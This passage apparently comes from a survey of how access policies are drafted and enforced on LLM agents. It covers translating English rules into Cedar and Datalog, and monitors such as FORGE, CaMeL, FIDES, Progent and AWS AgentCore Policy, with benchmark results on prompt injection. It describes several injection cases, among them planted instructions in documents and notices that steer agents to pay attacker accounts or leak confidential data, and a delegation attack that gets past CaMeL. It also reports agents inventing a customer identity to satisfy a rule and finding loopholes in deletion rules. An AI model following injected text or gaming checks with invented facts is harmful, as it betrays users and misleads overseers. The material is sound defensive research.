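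So that the reference policies would not depend on anyone's reading of English, a program generated 200 Cedar policies from structured specifications in 43 fields. A language model then described each specification in English. AutoCedar and a single-prompt method, both using GPT-6-Luna and given the correct vocabulary, translated the descriptions into Cedar. AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the reference in 178 cases, and the single-prompt method did so in 132.

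AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, and all 197 policies satisfied their own targets. Nineteen of the policies were still wrong because their targets were wrong, and 16 of those targets required the policy to allow something the reference denied. The solver had removed errors in writing the policy but not errors in interpreting the requirement. Real documents would probably produce more interpretation errors, because the English in this test was unusually explicit.

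The choice of vocabulary can also make a translation inaccurate. In another test, both methods created their own vocabulary from real requirements documents before deciding 316 requests. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. The single prompt's vocabulary could express 253, but its policies decided only 109 of those correctly. Almost all its wrong decisions concerned the health-records system, for which its actions and resources were too broad for its rules to make the necessary distinctions.

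### Comparison with the sentence

Habib and colleagues compared two other measures on the same output. In their system, Qwen3.8-27B fills in a fixed template with who may, must or must not do what, and under which condition, and ordinary software turns the template into rules. The result matched the annotator's version exactly for 44.5% of the 714 sentences. The researchers, with help from a language model, also checked each result against the original sentence without knowing which system had produced it, and judged 95.7% faithful.

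Exact matching mostly measures how closely a system follows the annotator's conventions, such as writing `appointment_detail` instead of `appointment_details`. Habib and colleagues' system matched the annotator on 29.6% of the 54 sentences about conference software but translated all 54 faithfully. A simpler method that was given the correct type of each rule matched on 74.1% and was faithful on 79.6%.

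The 95.7% figure is a lenient measure for a security system because it includes results with a "minor problem", such as a missing detail or a name that is too general. A resource name that is too general can give people access they should not have. Only 77.0% of the results had no problem.

A condition can also be lost when a faithfully translated policy is exported. The Policy Machine cannot check conditions such as "after registration closes", so the ordinary export turns them into comments, and 98 of 715 permissions would then apply at all times. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves these permissions out, so that the Policy Machine denies the requests unless the application handles them separately.

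### Checks that repeat the mistake

Suppose a model interprets "the assigned nurse may view the record" as applying to all nurses, and writes a rule that allows any nurse. When asked for tests, it proposes one with a nurse, who should be allowed, and one with a visitor, who should be denied. The rule passes both. Testing a nurse assigned to a different patient would expose the error, but a model that missed the distinction is unlikely to propose that test.

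The structured-decomposition system makes it more likely that a rule and its tests share the same errors. Software reads the conditions in the generated rule and adds any missing values to the tests of permitted requests, so that those requests meet every condition. If a test of a forbidden request would accidentally satisfy the rule, the software changes it to break one of the conditions. Neither step can reveal a condition missing from the rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge the danger of shared errors and plan to separate test writing from rule writing.

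Back-translation compares a translated rule with the original sentence. Habib and colleagues use a fixed template to write each rule back in English, then ask a language model whether the source sentence states that rule. A few simple checks catch translations that contain no rule. Together, these methods flagged 75 of the 714 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. They also caught most of the errors that the researchers planted. When the planted error was an overly broad resource, the model caught 90.8% of cases, while an older check of whether the rules were well formed caught 9.2%.

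The method is weakest at catching omitted conditions. Only four of the 31 errors were of this kind, but the check missed three of them, compared with two of the other 27. This is probably because the shortened rule still sounds like part of the original sentence. For example, "Students may register" is easy to accept when the original sentence allows students to register until a deadline.

The same model translated the rules and judged them. When gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, was the judge instead, the check found 24 of the 31 errors. With both judges, it found 27, so adding a second model helped, but the check still missed four errors.

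In *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model drafts an application's access policy from its code, comments and documentation, and a different model writes test requests with expected answers from the same material. Across 228 public software projects, policies written in the policy language OpenFGA gave the expected answer in 98.2% to 99.6% of tests, compared with 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego. Human reviewers judged 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample of 390 tests to be correct.

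On OpenFGA, the rate of agreement between policies and tests was higher than the share of tests that were correct. This suggests that some policies matched incorrect tests, although the sample is small enough that chance could explain the gap. Mostofa and colleagues warn that the two models' errors may be related because both models read the same evidence. For example, an outdated code comment can mislead both.

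### Rules drafted for each request

All these systems translate standing requirements. An assistant that handles email and payments also needs rules for individual requests, such as "pay the bill in this file". A model can draft these rules when the request arrives, but if it has already read an attacker's text, it might write rules that allow a payment to the attacker.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) avoids this by showing the drafting model only the logged-in user's request and a fixed list of tools that the operator has reviewed. The draft states where each sensitive argument must come from. For the bill, it might require the amount to come from the user's request and the recipient's account number to come from the named file. If an injected message leads the agent to pay a different account, ordinary software blocks the call because the account number did not come from that file.

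A policy drafted in advance will sometimes leave out a step the task needs. ToolFence lets a separate model approve additional permissions during the task. In one set of tests, removing this feature reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. But the agent that proposes these permissions has read untrusted text, so an attacker can indirectly influence its proposals.

With Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over many steps, it reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues attribute some of the remaining successful attacks to the reviewing model, which can approve overly broad permissions when a harmful action looks like a necessary part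 of the task.

*TraceGrant* also drafts its rules, which it calls a contract, from the user's request and a fixed list of tools before the agent reads anything else. It compared the drafts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks with reference contracts that one person wrote and another checked. Of the 97 drafts, 86 had no important differences from the reference, 6 were different but equivalent, 5 were too strict and none was too permissive. Finding none in 97 tasks is still consistent with a true rate of overly permissive contracts of up to about 3%.

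No attack succeeded in 949 AgentDojo cases or in 400 cases from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Without a defence, 9.64% of attacks had succeeded on AgentDojo and 85% on Agent Security Bench. The developers then ran 100 attacks designed with knowledge of the system and of each contract, and two succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had changed the account number. The contract correctly required the number to come from the bill, so the changed number passed the check.

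In the other, the user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notices. The attacker had added a new account number to a notice, and the agent changed the recipient as well as the amount. The contract required evidence for the amount but not for the recipient, which is an optional argument of that tool. The comparison with reference contracts had not revealed this gap. Because of the attack, its developers question whether the reference contracts covered optional arguments.

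In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a drafting model writes general rules before deployment, using descriptions of the tools, harmless example tasks and records of earlier attacks. The model therefore reads hostile text, but its instructions allow it to use the attack records only to restrict what agents may do. A solver checks each draft against fixed safety requirements, administrators review the result, and nobody changes the rules during use. Each user's original request determines which tools the agent may use for that task.

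ActGov still needs a model to establish facts while the agent is working, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary software makes the final decision, but a wrong fact can make it wrong. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo with any of four agent models, and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, ActGov reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed when there was no attack from 76.7% to 60.0%. When Zhang and colleagues used rules drafted for AgentDojo instead, the share fell to 10.0%, because those rules prevented attacks mainly by blocking most of the work.

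### What the user meant

TraceGrant's formal guarantee assumes that the contract stays within what the user authorised and that the evidence is genuine. Keeping untrusted text away from the drafting model makes the first assumption more plausible but does not prove it, because the request itself can be ambiguous. For example, the request to adjust the rent according to the notices does not specify whether the user wants the agent to update the account if the landlord really has changed banks. A contract that allows the change and one that forbids it are therefore both reasonable translations.

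The user's request can also contain the attacker's information. In a test of ToolFence's rules, five harmful actions got through, all in one task where the request gave the attacker's account as that of the user's new landlord. The software can check that the account number appears in the request, but not whether the user would still want to pay if they knew whose account it was.

### Automatic drafting and human review

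The main argument for automatic drafting is that few people can write formal rules. The managers and auditors who know what access each person should have usually don't know Rego or Cedar. Amazon already offers a tool that drafts Cedar rules from English. Reparo drafts and tests a policy for a software project in about five minutes, at a cost of $0.55 to $1.57.

Rules written by people also contain errors. Mostofa and colleagues ran the official validators on the policies that developers had included in the 228 projects, and between 40.6% and 55.7% failed, depending on the language. Validators find faults such as bad syntax and mismatched types, so these figures don't show how many policies gave the wrong people access. Still, the failures make hand-written policies a poor standard for judging generated ones. Even careful readers can disagree about what type of rule a sentence states. In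 Habib and colleagues' data, two annotators who classified the same sentences had an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The argument for human review is that software cannot detect a misunderstanding built into the target. AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies passed every check, and correcting them would have taken someone who knew what the requirement meant. It is less clear whether a reviewer would have noticed the errors. Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 people pairs of policy excerpts and asked which handled a particular request better. The participants chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. This measured their preference between two policies rather than their ability to find a fault in one, and the researchers say it did not test human review of the target.

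Indirect evidence suggests that people often approve what AI systems propose without much scrutiny. Vatsa and colleagues cite an industry survey in which fewer than half of developers said they always verify AI-generated code before release. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users accept the vast majority of its coding agent's permission requests. Neither finding concerns access rules, but a reviewer facing hundreds of generated rules has a similar reason to stop reading closely.

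Reviewers can do better if they have less to read. Habib and colleagues' check sends about one sentence in ten to a person. When it found a planted error in which a rule named too broad a resource, its explanation named both the wrong resource and the right one 81% of the time. AutoCedar shows each condition in plain English next to its source sentence. Questions about particular cases may be even easier to answer. A shop owner who cannot read Cedar can say whether the daily cap should allow one $500 refund just before midnight and another just after, and the answer gives the shop a test that does not depend on any model's interpretation of the policy.

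## Experiments with agents under enforced policies

A correctly translated rule can still stop an agent from completing its task. Researchers therefore run agents with and without a monitor and measure how much harm and how much useful work the monitor prevents. Most of these experiments use AgentDojo or $\tau^2$-Bench.

### What the benchmarks measure

AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark behind several of the earlier results, sets its ordinary tasks in a simulated bank, travel service, Slack workspace and office suite. In one task, the user asks the agent to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites, but one of the sites contains a hidden instruction to send a malicious link to someone else. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 949 attacked cases. After each run, a program checks whether the agent completed the user's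 task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

In $\tau^2$-Bench, a language model plays a customer of an airline or shop, and the agent has to help the customer while following several pages of written rules. There is no attacker. The scoring program compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and sometimes also checks what the agent told the customer.

Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. A rule violation is any executed action that the policy forbids, with or without an attacker. Task completion measures whether the user's task was done, and an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule. Palumbo and colleagues audited 1,368 $\tau^2$-Bench retail runs that had no monitor and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Of those 17 runs, 13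 received full marks. AgentDojo can overstate attack success, because it counts one of its attacks as successful if the agent attempts the calls, even when a monitor blocks them all.

### FORGE's event graph

FORGE, the Datalog monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, records what may have influenced each action. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document that contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads a confidential file and tries to email its contents.

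FORGE stores every message, tool call and result as a node in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A model's output gets an arrow from every message in its context. In this example, arrows lead from the vendor's document and the confidential file to the agent's next message, and from that message to the email. The following rules, with the names of the predicates simplified, block it:

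```
Untrusted(e) :- FromOutsider(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).
Secret(e)    :- Confidential(e).
Secret(e)    :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)      :- SendsOutside(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).
```

The second and fourth lines are recursive, so they carry both marks along the arrows to the email. FORGE denies the email because it has both marks and would leave the company. FORGE would allow an email to a colleague. It would also allow an email to leave the company if it depended only on the confidential file, since the user may have asked for it and no outsider's text could have prompted it. A company that never wants confidential data to leave needs a stricter rule.

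The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. A single log puts all their actions in one order, whereas the graph includes only the events that could have reached the agent in question. FORGE can block a harmless action if the graph has an unnecessary arrow, or allow a harmful one if an arrow is missing. Before each decision, FORGE waits until the graph includes everything that led to the action.

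The guarantee that no action the policy denies will run rests on two assumptions. The first is complete mediation. The second is that the facts FORGE gives the policy correctly describe the events, dependencies and identities involved, which Palumbo and colleagues call faithful observation. Agent code violates complete mediation if it opens its own network connection without using the libraries that FORGE monitors. A function that starts several tasks at once can violate faithful observation if those tasks exchange messages before FORGE has recorded them.

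Palumbo and colleagues tested a version of this rule on an agent using GPT-4.1-mini. The planted text was disguised as a system update, with an instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside auditor. With only a prompt forbidding such disclosures, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the rule, it made six attempts over five trials, and FORGE blocked them all. A harmless report reached a colleague in every trial. Five trials are too few to estimate a rate, but in these trials the rule, not the model's restraint, stopped the emails. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds.

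### One agent under four defences

The AgentDojo experiment was much larger, with five runs of every task and every attacked case, but it used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. All four setups in the table below include a prompt-based defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

One setup adds nothing else. Another has a model read the user's request and choose a list of permitted tools before the agent starts. The other two use FORGE. Its information-flow policy, taken from the research system FIDES, forbids any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted text, and restricts where confidential data can go. Its less strict argument policy checks whether the user requested this kind of action and whether the recipient or target came from the user or another approved source. Under this policy, an agent that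 has read a stranger's email can still pay a person the user named.

| Added to the repeated request | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| Tool list chosen by a model | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE, argument policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |

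The argument policy almost eliminated successful attacks, but the agent also completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. Under the information-flow policy, it completed fewer than half as many as without FORGE. That policy refused at least one call in 287 of the 485 runs without an attack, and the agent finished the task in only 10 of those 287. The argument policy refused calls in 151 runs, and the agent finished the task in 36 of them. Under either policy, the agent usually failed to finish a task after a refusal. It completed more tasks under the argument policy mainly because that policy refused calls less often.

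The 0.9% attack success rate overstates the harm. AgentDojo recorded 43 successful attacks in 4,745 runs under the argument policy, but in 33 of them FORGE had blocked every call the attacker wanted. The other 10 came from an attack that tries to make the agent mention the attacker's hotel in its reply, and a monitor on tool calls doesn't check replies.

A policy can also have gaps. In three runs without the repeated request, an attacker got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the dates matched the user's request, but the argument policy had no rule for checking the user's price limit.

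### Customer service under enforced rules

On $\tau^2$-Bench, the monitor usually increased task completion. Palumbo and colleagues translated the benchmark's written airline and retail rules into Datalog and ran three much newer models four times on each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. All the agents had the written rules in their prompts, whether or not FORGE was enforcing them.

| Agent's model | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
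|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |

Consistency improved more. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all four attempts on 34% of airline tasks without FORGE and on 62% with it.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight because they booked it by accident. The airline's rules don't accept that reason by itself, so the customer calls it a "change of plans" and keeps insisting. If the agent gives in, the cancellation changes the database and the agent fails the task. If FORGE blocks the call, the reservation stays intact and the agent receives a message explaining the problem. The agent can then check whether the booking qualifies for another reason, or refuse the request.

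The results fit this explanation. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and airline task. In those 33, average completion was 38.6% without FORGE and 69.7% with it. In the other 117, average completion was 84.8% both with and without FORGE. Gemini's small decline in the airline tasks came entirely from cases where FORGE blocked nothing, so it probably reflects chance variation between runs. In the two airline tasks where FORGE blocked Gemini's calls, completion rose.

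I think the two benchmarks gave opposite results mostly because their policies had different purposes. The $\tau^2$-Bench rules also define the correct outcome of each task, so a call that breaks them would often have caused the agent to fail the task anyway. The AgentDojo policies are general precautions, and many of the calls they block are legitimate steps. An improvement isn't guaranteed even on customer-service tasks, where the LEANGUARD monitor didn't produce one.

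A badly translated rule can also remove the benefit. Palumbo and colleagues had a model write five versions of the airline policy and ran each version 15 times across three tasks the model had not used to write them. Success rates ranged from 67% to 100%, compared with 100% for the hand-written policy. Seven of the eight failures were on one task, in which the generated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. Some versions required an approved reason for every cancellation, although the airline requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The recorded conversations used to check the translations contained no cancellation that should have been allowed, so a rule that blocked every cancellation looked correct.

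### CaMeL and FIDES

Unlike FORGE, which checks an agent's actions without changing its design, CaMeL redesigns the agent so that untrusted text never reaches the model that decides what to do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it splits the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short Python program, while the other reads untrusted data but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. If the user asks for a summary of some notes to go to Julie, the plan fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them and sends her the result. An instruction hidden in the notes may corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks.

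Later work found a weakness when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and a database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as its user's own words and wrote a plan that included emailing the outside address.

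Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If agents can pass on whatever their tools return, a system of two or more agents with an untrusted data source cannot guarantee that outsiders have no influence on the plan. They address this by splitting each delegated request into an instruction, which may not contain anything from a tool, and a separate set of values, which the receiving agent's planner can use but not read.

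The experiments tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each environment's tools among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. With the two-part requests, none succeeded in 949 cases per model. Success rates without any protection varied widely between models, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

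On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent also lowered task completion, by 21.6 percentage points on average and 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The two-part requests lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest models. Many failures occurred because the agent had to write its whole plan before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step when the data required one. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the plan continued unchanged.

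These tests cover only part of CaMeL's protection, because Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off its policies on data. Without them, an attacker who can't add a payment to the plan may still be able to change the account number in a payment the plan already contains. The interpreter's tracking is also known to miss some ways untrusted data can affect a value through the plan's "if" conditions.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that doesn't need the whole plan in advance. An agent's context becomes untrusted as soon as it includes untrusted text. FIDES delays this by storing such text in a variable and showing the agent only the variable's name. The agent can put that name into a tool call, and ordinary software fills in the contents.

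Some tasks require the agent to know what the text contains. If a user asks for a calendar entry whenever an email requests a meeting, the agent has to find out whether the email does. FIDES can have a separate model without tools read the email and answer only yes or no. An attacker might cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot carry instructions. If the answer is yes, the agent has the separate model extract the date and participants into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar.

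Costa and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo. By their own count, which excludes cases AgentDojo had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, and enforcing the policy as well reduced it to zero. The policy alone also stopped every attack, but the ordinary agent then completed about 42% of tasks, averaged over the four environments. FIDES, which combines the policy with hidden text, completed about 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, mainly because o1 made better use of the variables.

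Palumbo and colleagues applied the information-flow policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, without the hidden variables that FIDES uses to avoid refusals. FORGE's 33.2% result for that policy therefore does not measure FIDES as a whole.

### Progent and AgentSpec

Progent checks tool names and arguments against rules that a model keeps up to date. In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to include sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for that. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name.

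An SMT solver compares each proposed policy with the current one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while additions need approval. If an attacker's email leads the model to propose a policy that allows mail to a stranger, the solver detects the new permission, and the change takes effect only if somebody approves it. To ensure that new permissions always need approval, any update that allows even one new call must count as an addition, even if it also removes other permissions.

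On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person might have time to read each request. But the request for Slack access and the attacker's request both come from emails the agent has read. The solver can detect that each request adds a permission but not which one the user would want, so the protection depends on the approver's judgement.

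*Bounded Agents* (2026) later compared its own monitor with Progent under the same conditions, using hand-written policies for Progent. No attack succeeded against either. During attacks, agents completed 58.8% of banking tasks with the new monitor and 59.7% with Progent. For office tasks, the figures were 86.7% and 88.5%. The choice of monitor seems to have made little difference once each had a suitable policy.

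A rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) has three parts: an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment above a set amount, the system can ask the user to confirm it. The system can also make the agent re-examine its action, though this relies on the model again. These options make AgentSpec more flexible than a monitor that can only allow or block. *AgentSpec* tests its rules on agents that run code, agents that control robots and autonomous vehicles, so its results can't be ranked against those from AgentDojo. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, rates the AgentSpec study at moderate risk of bias, which is its rating for studies with a clear method but narrow benchmarks and results that nobody has independently repeated.

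### A perfect score on twenty scenarios

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) compared three versions of one policy: logical rules, a conventional program that adds up risk scores, and instructions for a language model. Each method received the same structured facts about a tool and a task, and decided whether to allow the action in 20 scenarios. Some scenarios involved a single action, and others a harmful combination, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside server. All three methods got all 20 right.

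If every method scores 100%, the test can't show which is better. It also can't show that any of them is very reliable, since 20 correct answers out of 20 are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14%. The same researchers designed the scenarios and the policy, and the scores fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations. The perfect scores therefore mostly confirm that the policy covered the dangers the researchers anticipated. The model judge's task was also easier than it would be in practice, because it received a list of facts and no text from an attacker.

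Judging whether a tool was safe to install proved harder. The logical rules reached 88% accuracy on 16 tools, half of them malicious, using each tool's description, system calls and observed effects. Adding an analysis of the source code revealed additional risky behaviour but also led the rules to reject harmless tools more often.

### Rules, model judges and prompt instructions

A prompt instruction is the easiest defence to add, and it can be worth having. In the FORGE experiment on AgentDojo, repeating the user's request reduced attack success from 25.2% to 14.1% and raised task completion from 79.0% to 83.7%. No other defence in that experiment improved both. But 14.1% is a high failure rate for an agent that can make payments, and instructions sometimes backfire. Kodathala tested "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, on two recent models. For one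 of them, none of the 20 attacks succeeded without spotlighting and two succeeded with it, though that could easily be chance.

A model's judgement can compete with rules when made early. In the AgentDojo experiment, having a model choose the tool list cut attack success to 3.1%. Task completion was 10.9 percentage points higher than with FORGE's argument policy, and the delay was shorter. I would consider that a reasonable trade for an agent whose mistakes are easy to undo. The remaining attacks matter more if the agent sends money, and a tool list cannot stop an agent that is allowed to make payments from paying the wrong person.

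Having a model check every action costs more. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on $\tau$-bench with two small open models of 9 and 20 billion parameters. The same model planned each step, proposed the action and then checked it. This used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge) as an agent that simply acted, although some of the increase came from the planning. By comparison, enforcing FORGE's rules on $\tau^2$-Bench added less than 4% to the average cost of a run and less than 7% to its duration.

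In the retail tasks, the 20-billion-parameter checker caught 94.1% of forbidden proposals. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, and they did no better unmonitored. Without the checker, the larger model completed 21.2% of retail tasks but broke at least one rule in each of those. The experiment let an action through after three rejections in a row, which happened in 28 runs. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence "Very Low", their lowest grade, because it comes from a single study.

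The difference in cost between these two experiments doesn't show whether rules are better than judges, because the models differed so much in ability. Rules have a clear advantage when the condition is exact and the facts come from a reliable source, since the check is then fast and gives the same answer however persuasive the agent or customer is. Ray's experiments showed how much a model judge's error rate can vary. But a semantic predicate needs a judge whatever language the policy is written in.

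Rules can also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks, and as models improve, there may be less harm for rules to prevent on a given test. Both models that Kodathala tested resisted every attack in a set of 20 banking cases without any defence. A monitor enforcing a strict list of approved payees therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, and it reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. This result doesn't show that new models are safe without a monitor, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and date from 2024. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model.

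### False facts and other routes

An agent can satisfy a rule by supplying a false fact. In one of Sah and colleagues' retail runs, the customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent received full marks for the task. The agent had filled in a required argument with a value that looked right, without any attacker prompting it. Invented identifiers were the most common violation in the retail tasks, occurring in 93.7% of the larger model's runs.

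Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result. FORGE's argument policy applies a similar test to recipients and targets, but also accepts values from the user. Neither test is enough to establish a customer's identity, which has to come from the login system.

What happens after a block depends on the agent and the message it receives. Palumbo and colleagues tested a group of agents that answer questions about drug safety and must register before querying a US government database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unregistered queries in 15 runs. When FORGE enforced the rule, it blocked 40 attempts and returned instructions for registering. The agents registered, tried again and answered all 15 questions correctly, as they had without FORGE. The average run took 67.3 seconds and cost 7.1 cents, up from 59.4 seconds and 5.9 cents.

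In a demonstration with a coding agent, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing its changes until a security scanner had checked them. The agent ran the scanner, which found that the new code was vulnerable to SQL injection. The agent then fixed the code, scanned it again and published it.

Weaker agents often get stuck. Sah and colleagues report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find an acceptable alternative and either looped or stalled until it ran out of turns. Dantas and colleagues write that the same study showed blocked agents finding other unsafe routes, but this overstates its results.

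Agents sometimes find another route that the rules allow by mistake. One of FORGE's rules lets an agent delete "the largest file" if the user asked for that, and checks the agent's choice against a list of files. After deleting the right file, an agent could request the list again and delete the next file, which would now be the largest. It could also run a search that returned only one file, which would then count as the largest. Palumbo and colleagues closed both gaps with a rule that denies the deletion if any list the agent has seen points to a different file.

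An improved rule can cover the new route only if that route passes through the monitor. In that case, the policy's author can use the blocked attempts to work out where to look.

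## Products in use and reported incidents

Researchers tested FORGE, CaMeL and Progent on simulated tasks. Since March 2026, AWS has sold a monitor that companies can use on their own agents. It uses ordinary software to check each tool call against exact rules. In November 2026, Google released a preview of a monitor that uses a language model to judge each call against rules in plain English.

### AgentCore Policy

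AWS's product, Policy, is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release on 3 March 2026. Agents call tools through a gateway, which creates those tools from a company's existing software interfaces. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the gateway checks each call against the company's Cedar rules before the tool runs. Once the company attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits.

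AWS's *Policy Overview* follows one refund through this process. The caller's login token contains the user number "user-123" and the username "refund-agent", and the tool call requests a refund of 450 on order 12345. The gateway builds a Cedar request from the token and the tool call. In that request, the user is the principal, the refund tool is the action, the gateway is the resource, and the tool's arguments are part of the context. The sample rule lets "refund-agent" pay refunds below $500, so Cedar allows the call.

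This request does not include the owner of order 12345. The shop therefore can't use a Cedar rule at this gateway to protect Mei Davis unless the owner's name is in the login token or in the tool call, which the model writes. The shop would have to check ownership in the refund tool or the database.

A company can first run its rules in a log-only mode, which records whether each request would have been allowed but blocks nothing. This helps the company find missing permissions before they inconvenience customers. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always deny, so the model doesn't try to call it.

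AWS's case for the product assumes that the model's plan can't be trusted. A fixed workflow is more predictable, but the company loses the flexibility of an agent, and any step that relies on the model's output can still go wrong in the same ways. Asking a person to approve each step slows the agent down, and AWS warns that it can lead to "approval fatigue". AWS gives no figure for this, but Anthropic's finding that users accept the vast majority of its coding agent's requests is consistent with the warning. Exact rules let the agent act freely within set limits, which the security team can change without touching the agent's code.

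These are a seller's descriptions of how its product should work. They contain no counts of the harmful calls it blocked or the legitimate calls it blocked by mistake, so the experiments with research monitors are better evidence of the drawbacks of such rules in practice.

### Traffic that AgentCore Policy does not see

AWS says the guarantee covers "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway". The rules also cover calls to other agents and to language models if those calls go through the gateway. But a shell command with its own network connection bypasses the gateway, so a company using the gateway still needs the sandboxes and credential controls described earlier.

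Rules that depend on an agent's history have further gaps. To connect the actions in one session, AWS attaches a token to requests as they pass between components. AgentCore's own components forward this token automatically, but a company has to program its own servers to forward it. AWS also says that history-based rules do not control requests between a gateway and an agent in different AWS accounts or regions, such as a gateway in Frankfurt and an agent in Ireland.

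### Drafting rules from English

Companies can write the rules by hand or describe them in English and have AWS's software draft them. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises against descriptions such as "Allow processing refunds under $500", which omits who may process them, and against vague conditions such as "reasonable". The software checks each draft against the list of tools and their arguments, and looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. A refund rule that omits the ownership condition would pass all these checks.

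Dogwood, the newer language for rules that depend on earlier events, has its own drafting tool. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the tool splits a document into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't enforce, translates the rest and compiles the result. If the compiler finds an error, the tool retries the translation using the error message.

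The tool sets aside rules that the monitor can't enforce, because it might otherwise produce a rule that compiles but enforces something else. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" does not refer to any particular action. The monitor can't remove social security numbers from notes, because it can only allow or block a call, not change it. Dogwood can't ban transfers at weekends, because it has no way to find the day of the week. It also can't limit a customer to ten transfers a day across several sessions.

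The compiler can't check whether a rule matches its author's intent, so AWS asks the document's owner to compare each rule with the sentence it came from. In one example, a bank wants to block transfers once the total "transferred" in 12 hours would exceed $50,000. It is unclear whether "transferred" includes failed attempts. The tool's rule counts every attempt, which AWS considers the safer reading of a cap.

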